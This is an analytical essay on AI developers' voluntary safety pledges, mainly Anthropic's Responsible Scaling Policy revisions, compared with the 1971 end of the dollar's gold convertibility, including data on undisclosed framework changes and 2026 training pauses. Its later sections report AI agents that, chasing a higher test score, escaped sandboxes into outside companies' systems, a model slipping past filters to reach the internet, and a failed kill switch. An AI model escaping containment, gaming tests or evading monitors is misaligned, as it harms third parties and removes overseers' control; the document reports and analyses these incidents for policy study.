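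Anthropic still put substantial effort into meeting level 3. It expected the security standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees, and it built classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. But level 3 never forced the company to stop, and by version 2.2 a pause had become unlikely. If the safeguards were late, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance. Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights only if those substitutes failed. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

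### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training or releasing models if it could not keep their risks acceptable in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company still listed the safeguards it thought dangerous models needed, but as recommendations to the whole industry, and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The requirements for security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers and for a strong argument for safety once models could automate AI research both became recommendations.

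Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from a high standard, which it could lower if rivals did not match it. It now starts from a lower standard and raises it if rivals raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and it promised to keep its level 3 protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever other companies did.

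Three new measures partly replaced the pledge. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. One goal was to find weaknesses in its safeguards better than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Another was to keep central records of all important AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. On 2 April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two goals, by launching some ambitious security research projects and by finishing an internal report on data retention. Meeting these goals shows little, since a company can launch a project without achieving anything. Anthropic did replace the launch goal with more detailed ones.

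Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. In it, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it argues partly that rivals' models are already dangerous, it must also disclose what it knows about those rivals and what it has done to alert the public, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Under the old pledge, a company could have avoided such disclosure by quietly deciding that its models fell below the threshold.

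The promise of outside review is the weakest of the three. It applies only when a report both covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one and omits so much from its published version that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is that capable, and its executives, board or Trust decide whether the published version omits that much. Anthropic said in February that none of its models yet required a review but that it was already running trials.

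Later revisions have not restored the pledge. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026) repeats the refusal to commit unilaterally. It also states explicitly that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, but this was never in doubt and creates no obligation. Version 3.2, later that month, tightened the policy modestly by giving the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, mainly revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The policy has since reached version 3.4.

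### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's first reason was that its tests were often ambiguous. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too. The company took precautions despite the ambiguity, but its uncertainty gave others little reason to do the same. Its second reason was that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and discussion of AI safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States. The third was that no company could provide the highest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

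The third reason is an odd one for dropping the pledge, which was a promise to wait if safeguards were not ready. Anthropic warned in the 2023 text that higher levels might require research breakthroughs. In version 2.2 it called the required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", though it had not yet specified those for level 4. Under the pledge, the company would have to stop if a safeguard proved impossible. That is a reason to drop the pledge only if stopping while competitors continued would do harm, so the third reason depends on Anthropic's argument about competition.

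Ambiguous test results made the pledge more demanding. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic might therefore have had to stop on evidence too weak to persuade anyone else to stop.

Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the pledge gave the company an incentive to misjudge its own models. Declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. The gold promise did not have this weakness, because the Treasury could not make it easier to keep by miscounting its gold.

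Karnofsky puts less emphasis on the political disappointment than the company does. He considers it old news and describes the revision mainly as a fix to a badly designed policy. He began pushing for the revision in February 2025, a year before it happened and three months before Anthropic published version 2.2 with the pledge still in it. He says the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would need protection from state-backed hackers. He thought the company could provide that protection in time only by pausing, potentially for years, or by putting so much effort into security that development slowed about as much.

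Anthropic may have dropped the pledge because it no longer served its purpose or because it was a burden. Karnofsky's account supports both explanations. He thought that a pause by Anthropic alone would do little for safety, and he also expected the pledge to require one soon. If the thresholds had seemed ten years away, the pledge's design would have been just as flawed but much less urgent to fix. The expected burden therefore probably affected the timing, even if Anthropic sincerely believed that the pledge was a mistake.

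In Williams and Freund's view, Anthropic could keep the pledge and pause when the time came, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow. They accept that dropping the pledge makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely, but they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If other informed readers shared that doubt, the pledge had lost some of its value before Anthropic withdrew it.

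### Whether the promise was ever unconditional

Karnofsky points to Anthropic's right to revise the policy, and also says he never intended such policies to make one careful developer stop while others continued. In 2023 he worked on the general idea of these policies with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's introduction to the idea suggested that a developer might continue if its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, provided it admitted that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky's 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment offered sample wording for an escape clause that would let a company stop following its commitments if a developer without such commitments was close to building more capable models.

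Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's scaling policy bound it. He had been questioning employees about what he took to be an earlier promise not to advance the state of AI. Many denied that Anthropic had made that promise, and in almost every conversation, he says, they contrasted it with the scaling policy, which they called an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. He argues that if Anthropic had meant to follow the policy only when others adopted something similar, it could have written that.

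Another critic says that people chose careers partly because of the pledge. Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in such claims but is surprised by how few specifics he has seen about who promised what to whom. Habryka's evidence is one person's recollection of mostly private conversations. Williams and Freund, who have no stake in that dispute, lend it some support. They also find that many people took the pledge as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

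An Anthropic researcher whose earlier public comments Habryka had cited replied that the policy did state clearly when the company would pause, and that the company was now changing the policy. Habryka answered that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Taken literally, his standard would mean that nearly every voluntary promise fails to count as a commitment, including the gold promise, which the United States could also withdraw on its own. How hard a promise is to change matters more. Karnofsky describes a year of effort to change Anthropic's policy, whereas Nixon needed a weekend to withdraw the gold promise.

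The written record supports each side for a different period. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to revise its policy but expected most changes to be incremental, and it expressly refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as an excuse. A reader could reasonably think that competition would not release the company from its pledge. From October 2024 the footnote allowed competition to do so, and anyone who read it knew the pledge was conditional.

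Yet Anthropic did not use the footnote in February 2026. It stated that the situation it feared had not arisen, so the condition for lowering its safeguards had not been met. If it had waited and then used the clause, it would have had to declare publicly that AI systems, including its own, had become dangerous. The pledge would also have stayed in the policy, ready to apply again once rivals improved. Karnofsky considered this option but thought staff would struggle with two incompatible plans. He also thought that if the company invoked the clause and nobody reacted, other developers would learn that they could drop inconvenient commitments. When Britain suspended its gold promise in 1797, it kept the rule that required it to return to gold. Anthropic chose to rewrite its rule, although it had a clause that provided for a similar kind of suspension.

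### Allowances for less careful rivals

OpenAI adopted its own escape clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI listed the clause in its summary of changes, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how safety frameworks change. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, but the second version was still the latest in the collection Zhu analysed that September.

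The last two conditions may restrain OpenAI less than they appear to. Suppose its filters stop 95 percent of dangerous requests and those on a rival's equally capable model stop 20 percent. Anyone OpenAI refuses can go to the rival, so OpenAI might reasonably judge that weakening its filters would add little to the overall risk. If its filters stopped only 30 percent, they would still be more protective than the rival's. The least careful developer could therefore lead a more careful one to lower its standards, although OpenAI would have to admit publicly that it was doing so.

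Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, was two months into a four-month wait when a rival released an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. Larkfield's obligations would depend on which developer's rules it had copied.

| Rules | May Larkfield stop waiting? | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | No, unless the rival is about to cause a global catastrophe | Finish the filters |
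| Anthropic, 2025 | Yes, if the rival's conduct seriously endangers the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes, if it judges that overall risk would not meaningfully rise | Announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes, in most circumstances | Explain its reasoning in a Risk Report |

Google DeepMind made a similar allowance in version 3.0 of its framework, which lets it consider how much risk a model adds to the risk from competitors' models. In February 2025, Google had also removed the pledge in its general AI principles not to develop AI for weapons. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI replaced its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, without publishing any account of its changes.

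### Changes that developers did not announce

Zhu set out to measure how much a reader could learn about such changes from the developers themselves. The collection covers all twelve developers that published frameworks after the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul, but only seven had more than one version to compare. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what the commitment covered, how strongly it bound the company, or what followed from a test result.

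Of the commitments that changed materially between versions, 75 percent became weaker, disappeared or moved to a document outside the binding part of the framework. Zhu then compared each change with the developer's own account, such as a list of changes or an announcement. On the strict count, readers could not identify 64 percent of the material changes from these accounts. That figure includes changes the developer mentioned only in general terms, for instance by writing that it had revised a group of requirements without saying how. The figure is 30 percent on the lenient count, which leaves those changes out. The table covers the eight revisions for which developers published an account and omits the other four, for which xAI published none.

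| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Unidentifiable (strict) | Unidentifiable (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first to second | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
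| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Developers were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict count, readers could not identify 70 percent of the weakened commitments, against 52 percent of the strengthened ones. Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that substantially sped up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. It removed the figure and the dates, so that the threshold referred only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI's summary of changes omitted a new footnote saying that compressed or adapted versions of a model below its high-risk threshold ordinarily need no extra safeguards.

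Anthropic explained the end of the pause pledge at length, so Zhu counts that change as announced. But Anthropic never mentioned that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards. In version 2.2, the list's only entry was the ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic described version 3.1 as making two clarifications that did not significantly change the substance, along with some smaller edits. Zhu found five material changes in it, two of which could not be identified from the company's written summaries. Anthropic did publish a marked-up copy showing every edit, as it does for most revisions, but it did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

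The 75 percent figure excludes the 173 commitments that Zhu found developers had added. With those included, weakened, removed and relocated commitments make up about 48 percent of all material changes, and developers seem to have rewritten the frameworks more than they hollowed them out. Both additions and losses can be trivial, but the method gives every change equal weight, so the end of the pause pledge counts the same as a narrower reporting duty. The method also counts commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another as weakened, although excluding them lowers the 75 percent figure only to 70 percent.

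The coding has weaknesses too. Versions of Claude, which Anthropic makes, did the first round and all the independent checks. Zhu, who designed the rules, settled the disputed cases and was the only human coder. Agreement was high on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but lower on whether the developer had announced the change. On that question, two further Claude models scored about 0.6 on an agreement scale where 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether an announcement was full or partial, which affects the strict count more than the lenient one. The finding that developers left a substantial share of changes unmentioned is therefore safer than the headline figure of 64 percent. Zhu does not claim that the developers meant to hide anything.

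### Promises that stayed in place

A company can also fail to keep a promise it hasn't changed. In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed by 2024 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

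A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security and the scores can reflect only what they disclosed. But the White House commitments gave outsiders no other way to check. The scores also provide little evidence about whether companies abandon promises that become harder to keep, since most of these commitments were fairly easy to honour and the study did not follow them over time. They do suggest that when nobody checks, companies may not show that they are keeping even easy promises.

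### A speech and a document

In a single televised speech, Nixon stopped gold payments to every central bank but left the promise to make them formally in place. Anthropic, by contrast, kept its existing safeguards and withdrew its promise about future ones. The change removed no existing protection, but it ended the assurance that Anthropic would stop if a later model became too dangerous for the safeguards available.

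Nixon's advisers planned in secret because they feared a run on US gold. Anthropic also did not face that danger, since people who rely on a safety pledge have nothing to redeem before it ends. A developer can therefore loosen its commitments over several years without forcing a crisis. It could also consult the public before making a large change, which Nixon could not do. Anthropic showed drafts of version 3.0 privately to some readers and published it on the day it took effect.

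The American gold promise had also weakened gradually before Nixon's speech, and that gradual weakening resembles the revision of safety frameworks more closely than the speech does. But the Treasury published its gold stock and what it owed to foreign governments, so anyone could follow the decline by comparing two numbers. To find everything that changed in Anthropic's policy in February 2026, a reader had to compare two long documents with 86 material changes between them. The company's own account did not mention 27 of those changes, even in general terms.

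## Whether competition acts on developers as the gold drain acted on the dollar

When Anthropic ended the pause pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, it blamed a "collective action problem," in which the total risk from AI depends on what several developers do and no single developer can control it. Competition plays the same role in this explanation as the shrinking gold stock does in accounts of 1971. A developer that waits until its safeguards are ready uses up its lead over rivals, much as the Treasury used up gold. But the two pressures differ, and some of the differences should have made the pause pledge easier to keep than the gold promise.

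### Matching the parts

| In 1971 | For an AI developer | Where the pairing fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gold stock | Technical lead and revenue | Rivals can erode a lead even if the developer never waits |
| Foreign central banks | The public | The public has nothing to exchange |
| Exchange of dollars for gold | A model crossing a threshold | The developer runs the test itself |
| Run on gold | No counterpart | Doubting a safety pledge takes nothing from the developer |
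| Dominant issuer | One of several close rivals | Rivals gain when the developer waits |
| Loss on dollars held | Exposure to a dangerous model | The victims may never have heard of the pledge |

A developer's reserve is its lead over competitors, which is smaller relative to its promises than the Treasury's gold was. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Dividing a developer's lead by the wait its pledge requires gives a rough counterpart to the gold coverage ratio. If a developer is three months ahead and must wait four, its lead covers 75 percent of the wait, close to the Treasury's ratio in March 1968. If the safeguards take two years, the sort of delay Karnofsky feared, the lead covers 12.5 percent. In 1959 the United States had enough gold to redeem every official dollar twice, but a company that promises to wait as long as necessary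 has probably never had a lead long enough to cover the wait.

Central banks could test the gold promise on any working day by asking for gold. Outsiders had no similar way to test Anthropic's pledge to pause, which applied only if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready. That never happened between 2023 and 2026, so they never learned whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge. A threshold also tends to impose its whole burden at once. The Treasury could sell gold a little at a time and keep the gold window open. A developer has fewer ways to spread out the burden, though it can release a model to a few selected partners first, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done.

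Developers also face no equivalent of the run on gold, because public doubt about a safety pledge does not shorten a developer's lead. Belief in the pledge may even hurt the developer more than doubt, because investors who expected it to stop for two years would pay less for its shares. The closest equivalent would be a run among the developers themselves. If each expects the others to loosen their rules, each expects to fall behind by keeping its own, and the escape clauses that refer to rivals' conduct let them act on that expectation.

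Competition for customers played little part in 1971, since no rival issuer won them whenever the Treasury sold gold. A developer's rivals do gain if it waits, which makes its promise harder to keep. They can also discourage it from breaking the promise, because researchers and customers who care about safety can go elsewhere. Amodei calls this second effect a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. His evidence is his own experience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise such practices partly to show that they would fit in.

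The losses also fall on different people. A central bank that had kept dollars instead of gold could calculate its loss and complain to Washington. If a developer releases a model that it would once have held back, and someone uses it to make a weapon, most of the victims will have had no dealings with the company. Before the attack, they could not have shown a loss, because only their risk had changed. Under the weak version of the claim about pledges, a developer therefore loses little by breaking a safety pledge. Employees are more like the central banks than the public is, because a developer needs their work and they can withdraw it.

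### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic feared that the least careful developers would set the pace if a careful one stopped. It added that the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Kaplan told *Time*, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

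In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any single lab from slowing down. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports 1,134 signatories, while Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* puts the number above 1,200. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the wording, so the letter is not wholly independent evidence of what employees think.

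The Axios headline refers to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. This fairly describes the developers' revenue, since a company that pauses alone loses sales and one that carries on while its rival pauses gains them. But Kaplan's claim was about safety, and it doesn't follow from the commercial one, because a pause could ruin the company and still make everyone else safer.

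### When pausing alone makes things worse

Suppose Larkfield and one rival are equally close to building a dangerously capable model, and the chance of a catastrophe depends on which finishes first. If Larkfield does, the chance is 10 percent without its new filters and 4 percent with them. If the rival does, the chance is 20 percent, or 8 percent if it too has waited for better safeguards. Each company has an even chance of finishing first if both continue or both wait, but a company that waits alone has only a 10 percent chance of finishing first. The table gives the resulting chance of a catastrophe.

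| | Rival continues | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield continues | 15% | 9.8% |
| Larkfield waits | 18.4% | 6% |

If the rival continues, Larkfield raises the risk to 18.4 percent by waiting (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 20). In that case Kaplan is right, and stopping even does harm. But if the rival waits, Larkfield reduces the risk from 9.8 to 6 percent by waiting too. A company that cared only about safety would therefore do whatever its rival did. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The players lack confidence in each other, and a promise to wait if the other waits would serve them better than an unconditional promise or none.

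The risk is 18.4 percent if Larkfield almost always loses first place by waiting. If it keeps a 40 percent chance of finishing first, because the wait is short or the rival is slow, the risk falls to 13.6 percent, and pausing alone is safer than continuing. The two choices are equally risky when Larkfield keeps a chance of about 31 percent, so it can give up more than a third of its original chance of finishing first and still reduce the risk by pausing.

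Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how the rival responds. If the rival cuts corners to finish sooner and take Larkfield's customers, the risk from its model might rise from 20 to 25 percent. Larkfield would then need to keep a 48 percent chance of finishing first for the pause to be worthwhile, which leaves almost no room for one. But the rival might also wait, and a 28 percent chance of that is enough to make the pause worthwhile, even if Larkfield would otherwise almost always lose first place.

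The argument against pausing alone also requires the rival to be the more dangerous company. If the rival's model carried the same 10 percent risk as Larkfield's, a lone pause would reduce the overall risk slightly, to 9.4 percent, even though the rival nearly always won. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, one reader defends Anthropic by arguing that stopping alone is a bad bet if its leaders think things have about an 80 percent chance of going well in their hands and 60 percent in anyone else's. But people at several companies may sincerely believe this about themselves, in which case none of them will stop.

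This arithmetic leaves out some effects that Anthropic cares about but that are hard to quantify. A company that had stopped training could put more people on safety research, but after a long pause they would be studying models less capable than its competitors'. The company might persuade governments to act by explaining why it had stopped, or politicians might dismiss the announcement as marketing.

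Anthropic still promises to delay in two of the situations where waiting makes sense. The promises in Version 3.0 depend on Anthropic's competitors and apply once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, such as one that could double the pace of AI progress. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and it needs time to match their safeguards.

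The word "all" makes the condition hard to meet. If five such competitors each independently had an 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five did would be 33 percent. The requirement for clear or strong evidence also lets Anthropic continue in doubtful cases, whereas under version 2.2 doubt about a model counted in favour of stopping. Neither commitment covers a developer with a modest lead whose rivals might follow it, although on Larkfield's figures such a developer could reduce the risk by waiting. In a third commitment, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is better than its own and no more expensive to adopt, but not necessarily to delay a model in the meantime.

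### Leaving early

Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Nixon also acted before he had to, with $10 billion in gold left, but by then the Treasury had paid out gold for more than a decade. Anthropic had never paused under its pledge. It was as if Eisenhower had closed the gold window in 1959, when reserves were ample, because he expected a drain in the 1960s. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because its lead over competitors would have covered only a small part of a long pause.

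Anthropic faced nothing like the run on gold, so it could have kept its pledge until one of its models crossed a threshold and a careless rival pressed ahead. The case for leaving early rested on planning, because a company that expects to stop needs different staff, contracts and finances from one that expects to carry on, and protection against state-backed hackers takes a long time to build. By leaving early, Anthropic gave up the chance to find out whether its rivals would follow.

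### Restraint without a pledge

Developers held back anyway in the months that followed. OpenAI paused some of its most important training twice, and Anthropic postponed training its next model.

| Episode | What stopped | What continued | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release; the largest planned run remained on hold | Smaller training runs and evaluations | A break-in by its own models, and a model that might be critically dangerous |
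| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its latest models | ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers | A research model's escape from a restricted environment |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Other research and development | A higher standard for security and alignment |

The first episode began when OpenAI's AI agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, broke out of a closed environment and into the systems of at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards for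 its results. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that many Astra projects were still waiting to meet stricter security rules.

On 20 September a research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, says that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier one, but still stopped training its latest models until 1 October and decided to start a new run instead of resuming the one in which the escape happened.

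Anthropic's delay came closest to what the old pledge would have required, since the company was waiting for safeguards nine months after withdrawing its promise to do so. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had before training its next generation of models, and so postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

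### How much the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. In November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They were arguing for shared limits on all developers, which gave them a reason to stress how much a developer loses by acting alone.

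Other evidence suggests a smaller sacrifice. When OpenAI restricted its research over the summer, its computing power "moved rather than stopped", according to The Next Web. Customers could use ChatGPT throughout the September pause. Earlier that month, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had closed its 200-dollar ChatGPT Pro plan to new subscribers. OpenAI would therefore probably have found other uses for any chips freed by a training pause. It also began releasing Astra only weeks after the August announcement, according to Fortune (2026).

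The new monitoring may cost more than the pauses because it has no end date. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. If running those models for an experiment cost $10 million, monitoring them would add about $2 million.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", given how close together the American companies are. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports a much smaller effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the delay postpones them by a median of only two to three days in the group's model, or about 5 percent of the six weeks, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The main reason the effect is so small is that Anthropic postponed one training run without stopping its research,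 so its researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait.

Both men can be right, because a six-week delay to a new model might lose Anthropic substantial revenue and still give the world almost no extra time to prepare. Anthropic also has a less conspicuous rule, which is to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this rule throughout the coming acceleration, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. The rule would gain several times as much time as the pretraining delay, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

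Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Someone replied that an employee would expose such a public deception. That is plausible, but relying on employees to speak out is a weaker safeguard than a published gold stock.

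These episodes count against the simplest form of the strong claim, in which a powerful actor gives up restraint as soon as it requires a sacrifice. They are weaker evidence on whether a developer would accept a much longer pause. OpenAI stopped for two weeks and then for eleven days, and Anthropic planned a delay of at least six weeks, but Karnofsky thought the old pause pledge might require a pause of years, which both companies might well refuse.

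The pauses also did not settle whether rivals follow or speed up when one developer pauses. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic did not immediately follow OpenAI. But by late September it had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training, after finding that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. OpenAI's example may have influenced Anthropic, but both companies were also reacting to similar accidents.

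### What prompted them

The accidents explain most of what OpenAI did. If it had kept training in an environment its models could escape, they might have broken into another company's systems, exposing OpenAI to lawsuits and worse. A purely selfish company would have repaired the environment too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model. In September, however, OpenAI had already blocked the gap at two separate layers, and it could have resumed training sooner if closing the gap had been its only aim. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* suggests that OpenAI was more cautious partly because its kill switch had failed.

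Staff were another source of pressure. OpenAI's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior people who had worked on safety had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have followed if the company had not paused. Freedman is an outsider, but his opinion fits the comparison between employees and central banks. A threat to resign can put some of the same pressure on a developer that a threat to take gold put on the United States in the 1960s, at least while the developer still needs people for its research.

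Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and it is hard to tell which way that pushed them. Investors dislike a company that falls behind, but another break-in just before the sale might have frightened them more. I would need internal documents to tell which concern influenced the companies more, and neither has published any.

The law seems to have mattered less. The federal government's review of new models was voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European rules, mainly covers models that the company has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. An escape during training might be one of those cases, but a duty to assess and manage that risk would not necessarily require the company to stop training. Anthropic did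 have future law in mind. Amodei announced the delay in an essay proposing federal legislation, and described the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration that it believed in the principles behind the proposal.

OpenAI's framework may have required part of the August restraint. It called for halting development of any model at the Critical level until the company had safeguards to match. That rule cannot explain the two-week pause, which followed the July break-in and preceded the finding about Astra. It could explain the restrictions on Astra after 7 August, and if so, they are the best example from 2026 of a developer keeping an expensive promise. But at that point OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might be Critical. It later gave Astra that rating and released the model anyway, with added safeguards.

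In September OpenAI said it had stopped because of the escape and did not cite a threshold. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed that developers should be required to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn such practices into rules. Anthropic had no promise that applied either. Its policy required a delay only if it had a clear lead or if all its competitors had strong safeguards, and Amodei was describing a race in which the leading American companies were a few months apart.

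## What breaking the promise cost

At Camp David, Burns predicted that other countries would retaliate if the United States closed the gold window, while Connally thought they would put up with it. Their disagreement matters here because the weak version of the claim about pledges depends on how much damage breaking one does. Connally was largely right about the dollar, because foreign governments had few alternatives.

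### Central banks kept their dollars

A central bank that had lost its claim on American gold could hold another currency instead of dollars. The first two columns of percentages in the table come from *Will the Euro Eventually Surpass the Dollar As Leading International Reserve Currency?* (Chinn and Frankel, 2006). The last column shows the dollar's share recalculated to exclude reserves of unspecified currency.

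| End of year | Dollar share of all currency reserves | Currency unspecified | Dollar share of specified reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 56.1% | 22.9% | 73% |
| 1973 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 84% |
| 1977 | 79.2% | 4.1% | 83% |
| 1982 | 57.9% | 6.5% | 62% |
| 1992 | 48.9% | 13.3% | 56% |
| 2003 | 63.8% | 6.8% | 68% |

The dollar's share hardly moved between 1973 and 1977, as the last column shows. It seems to jump because the unspecified reserves shrank. The IMF's annual report for 1979 also put the share at roughly four-fifths throughout the period since 1970.

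The dollar's share of reserves did fall after 1977, though partly for bookkeeping reasons. In 1979 eight European countries deposited a fifth of their gold and dollar reserves with a common fund and received a new unit, the ECU, in exchange. Leaving out ECUs raises the dollar's 1982 share from 62 to 73 percent, the same as in 1965. The dollar's falling value also reduced its share without anyone selling dollars. A bank with 80 million dollars and 20 million dollars' worth of marks has 80 percent of its reserves in dollars, but only 76 percent after the mark rises by a quarter.

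Central banks bought more dollars during the crisis. Their claims on the United States grew by about 27 billion dollars in 1971 and 10 billion in 1972, according to the IMF. They were mostly buying dollars to stop their own currencies from rising, not because they had confidence in the dollar. A government that sold dollars to punish the United States would have pushed up its own currency and hurt its exporters.

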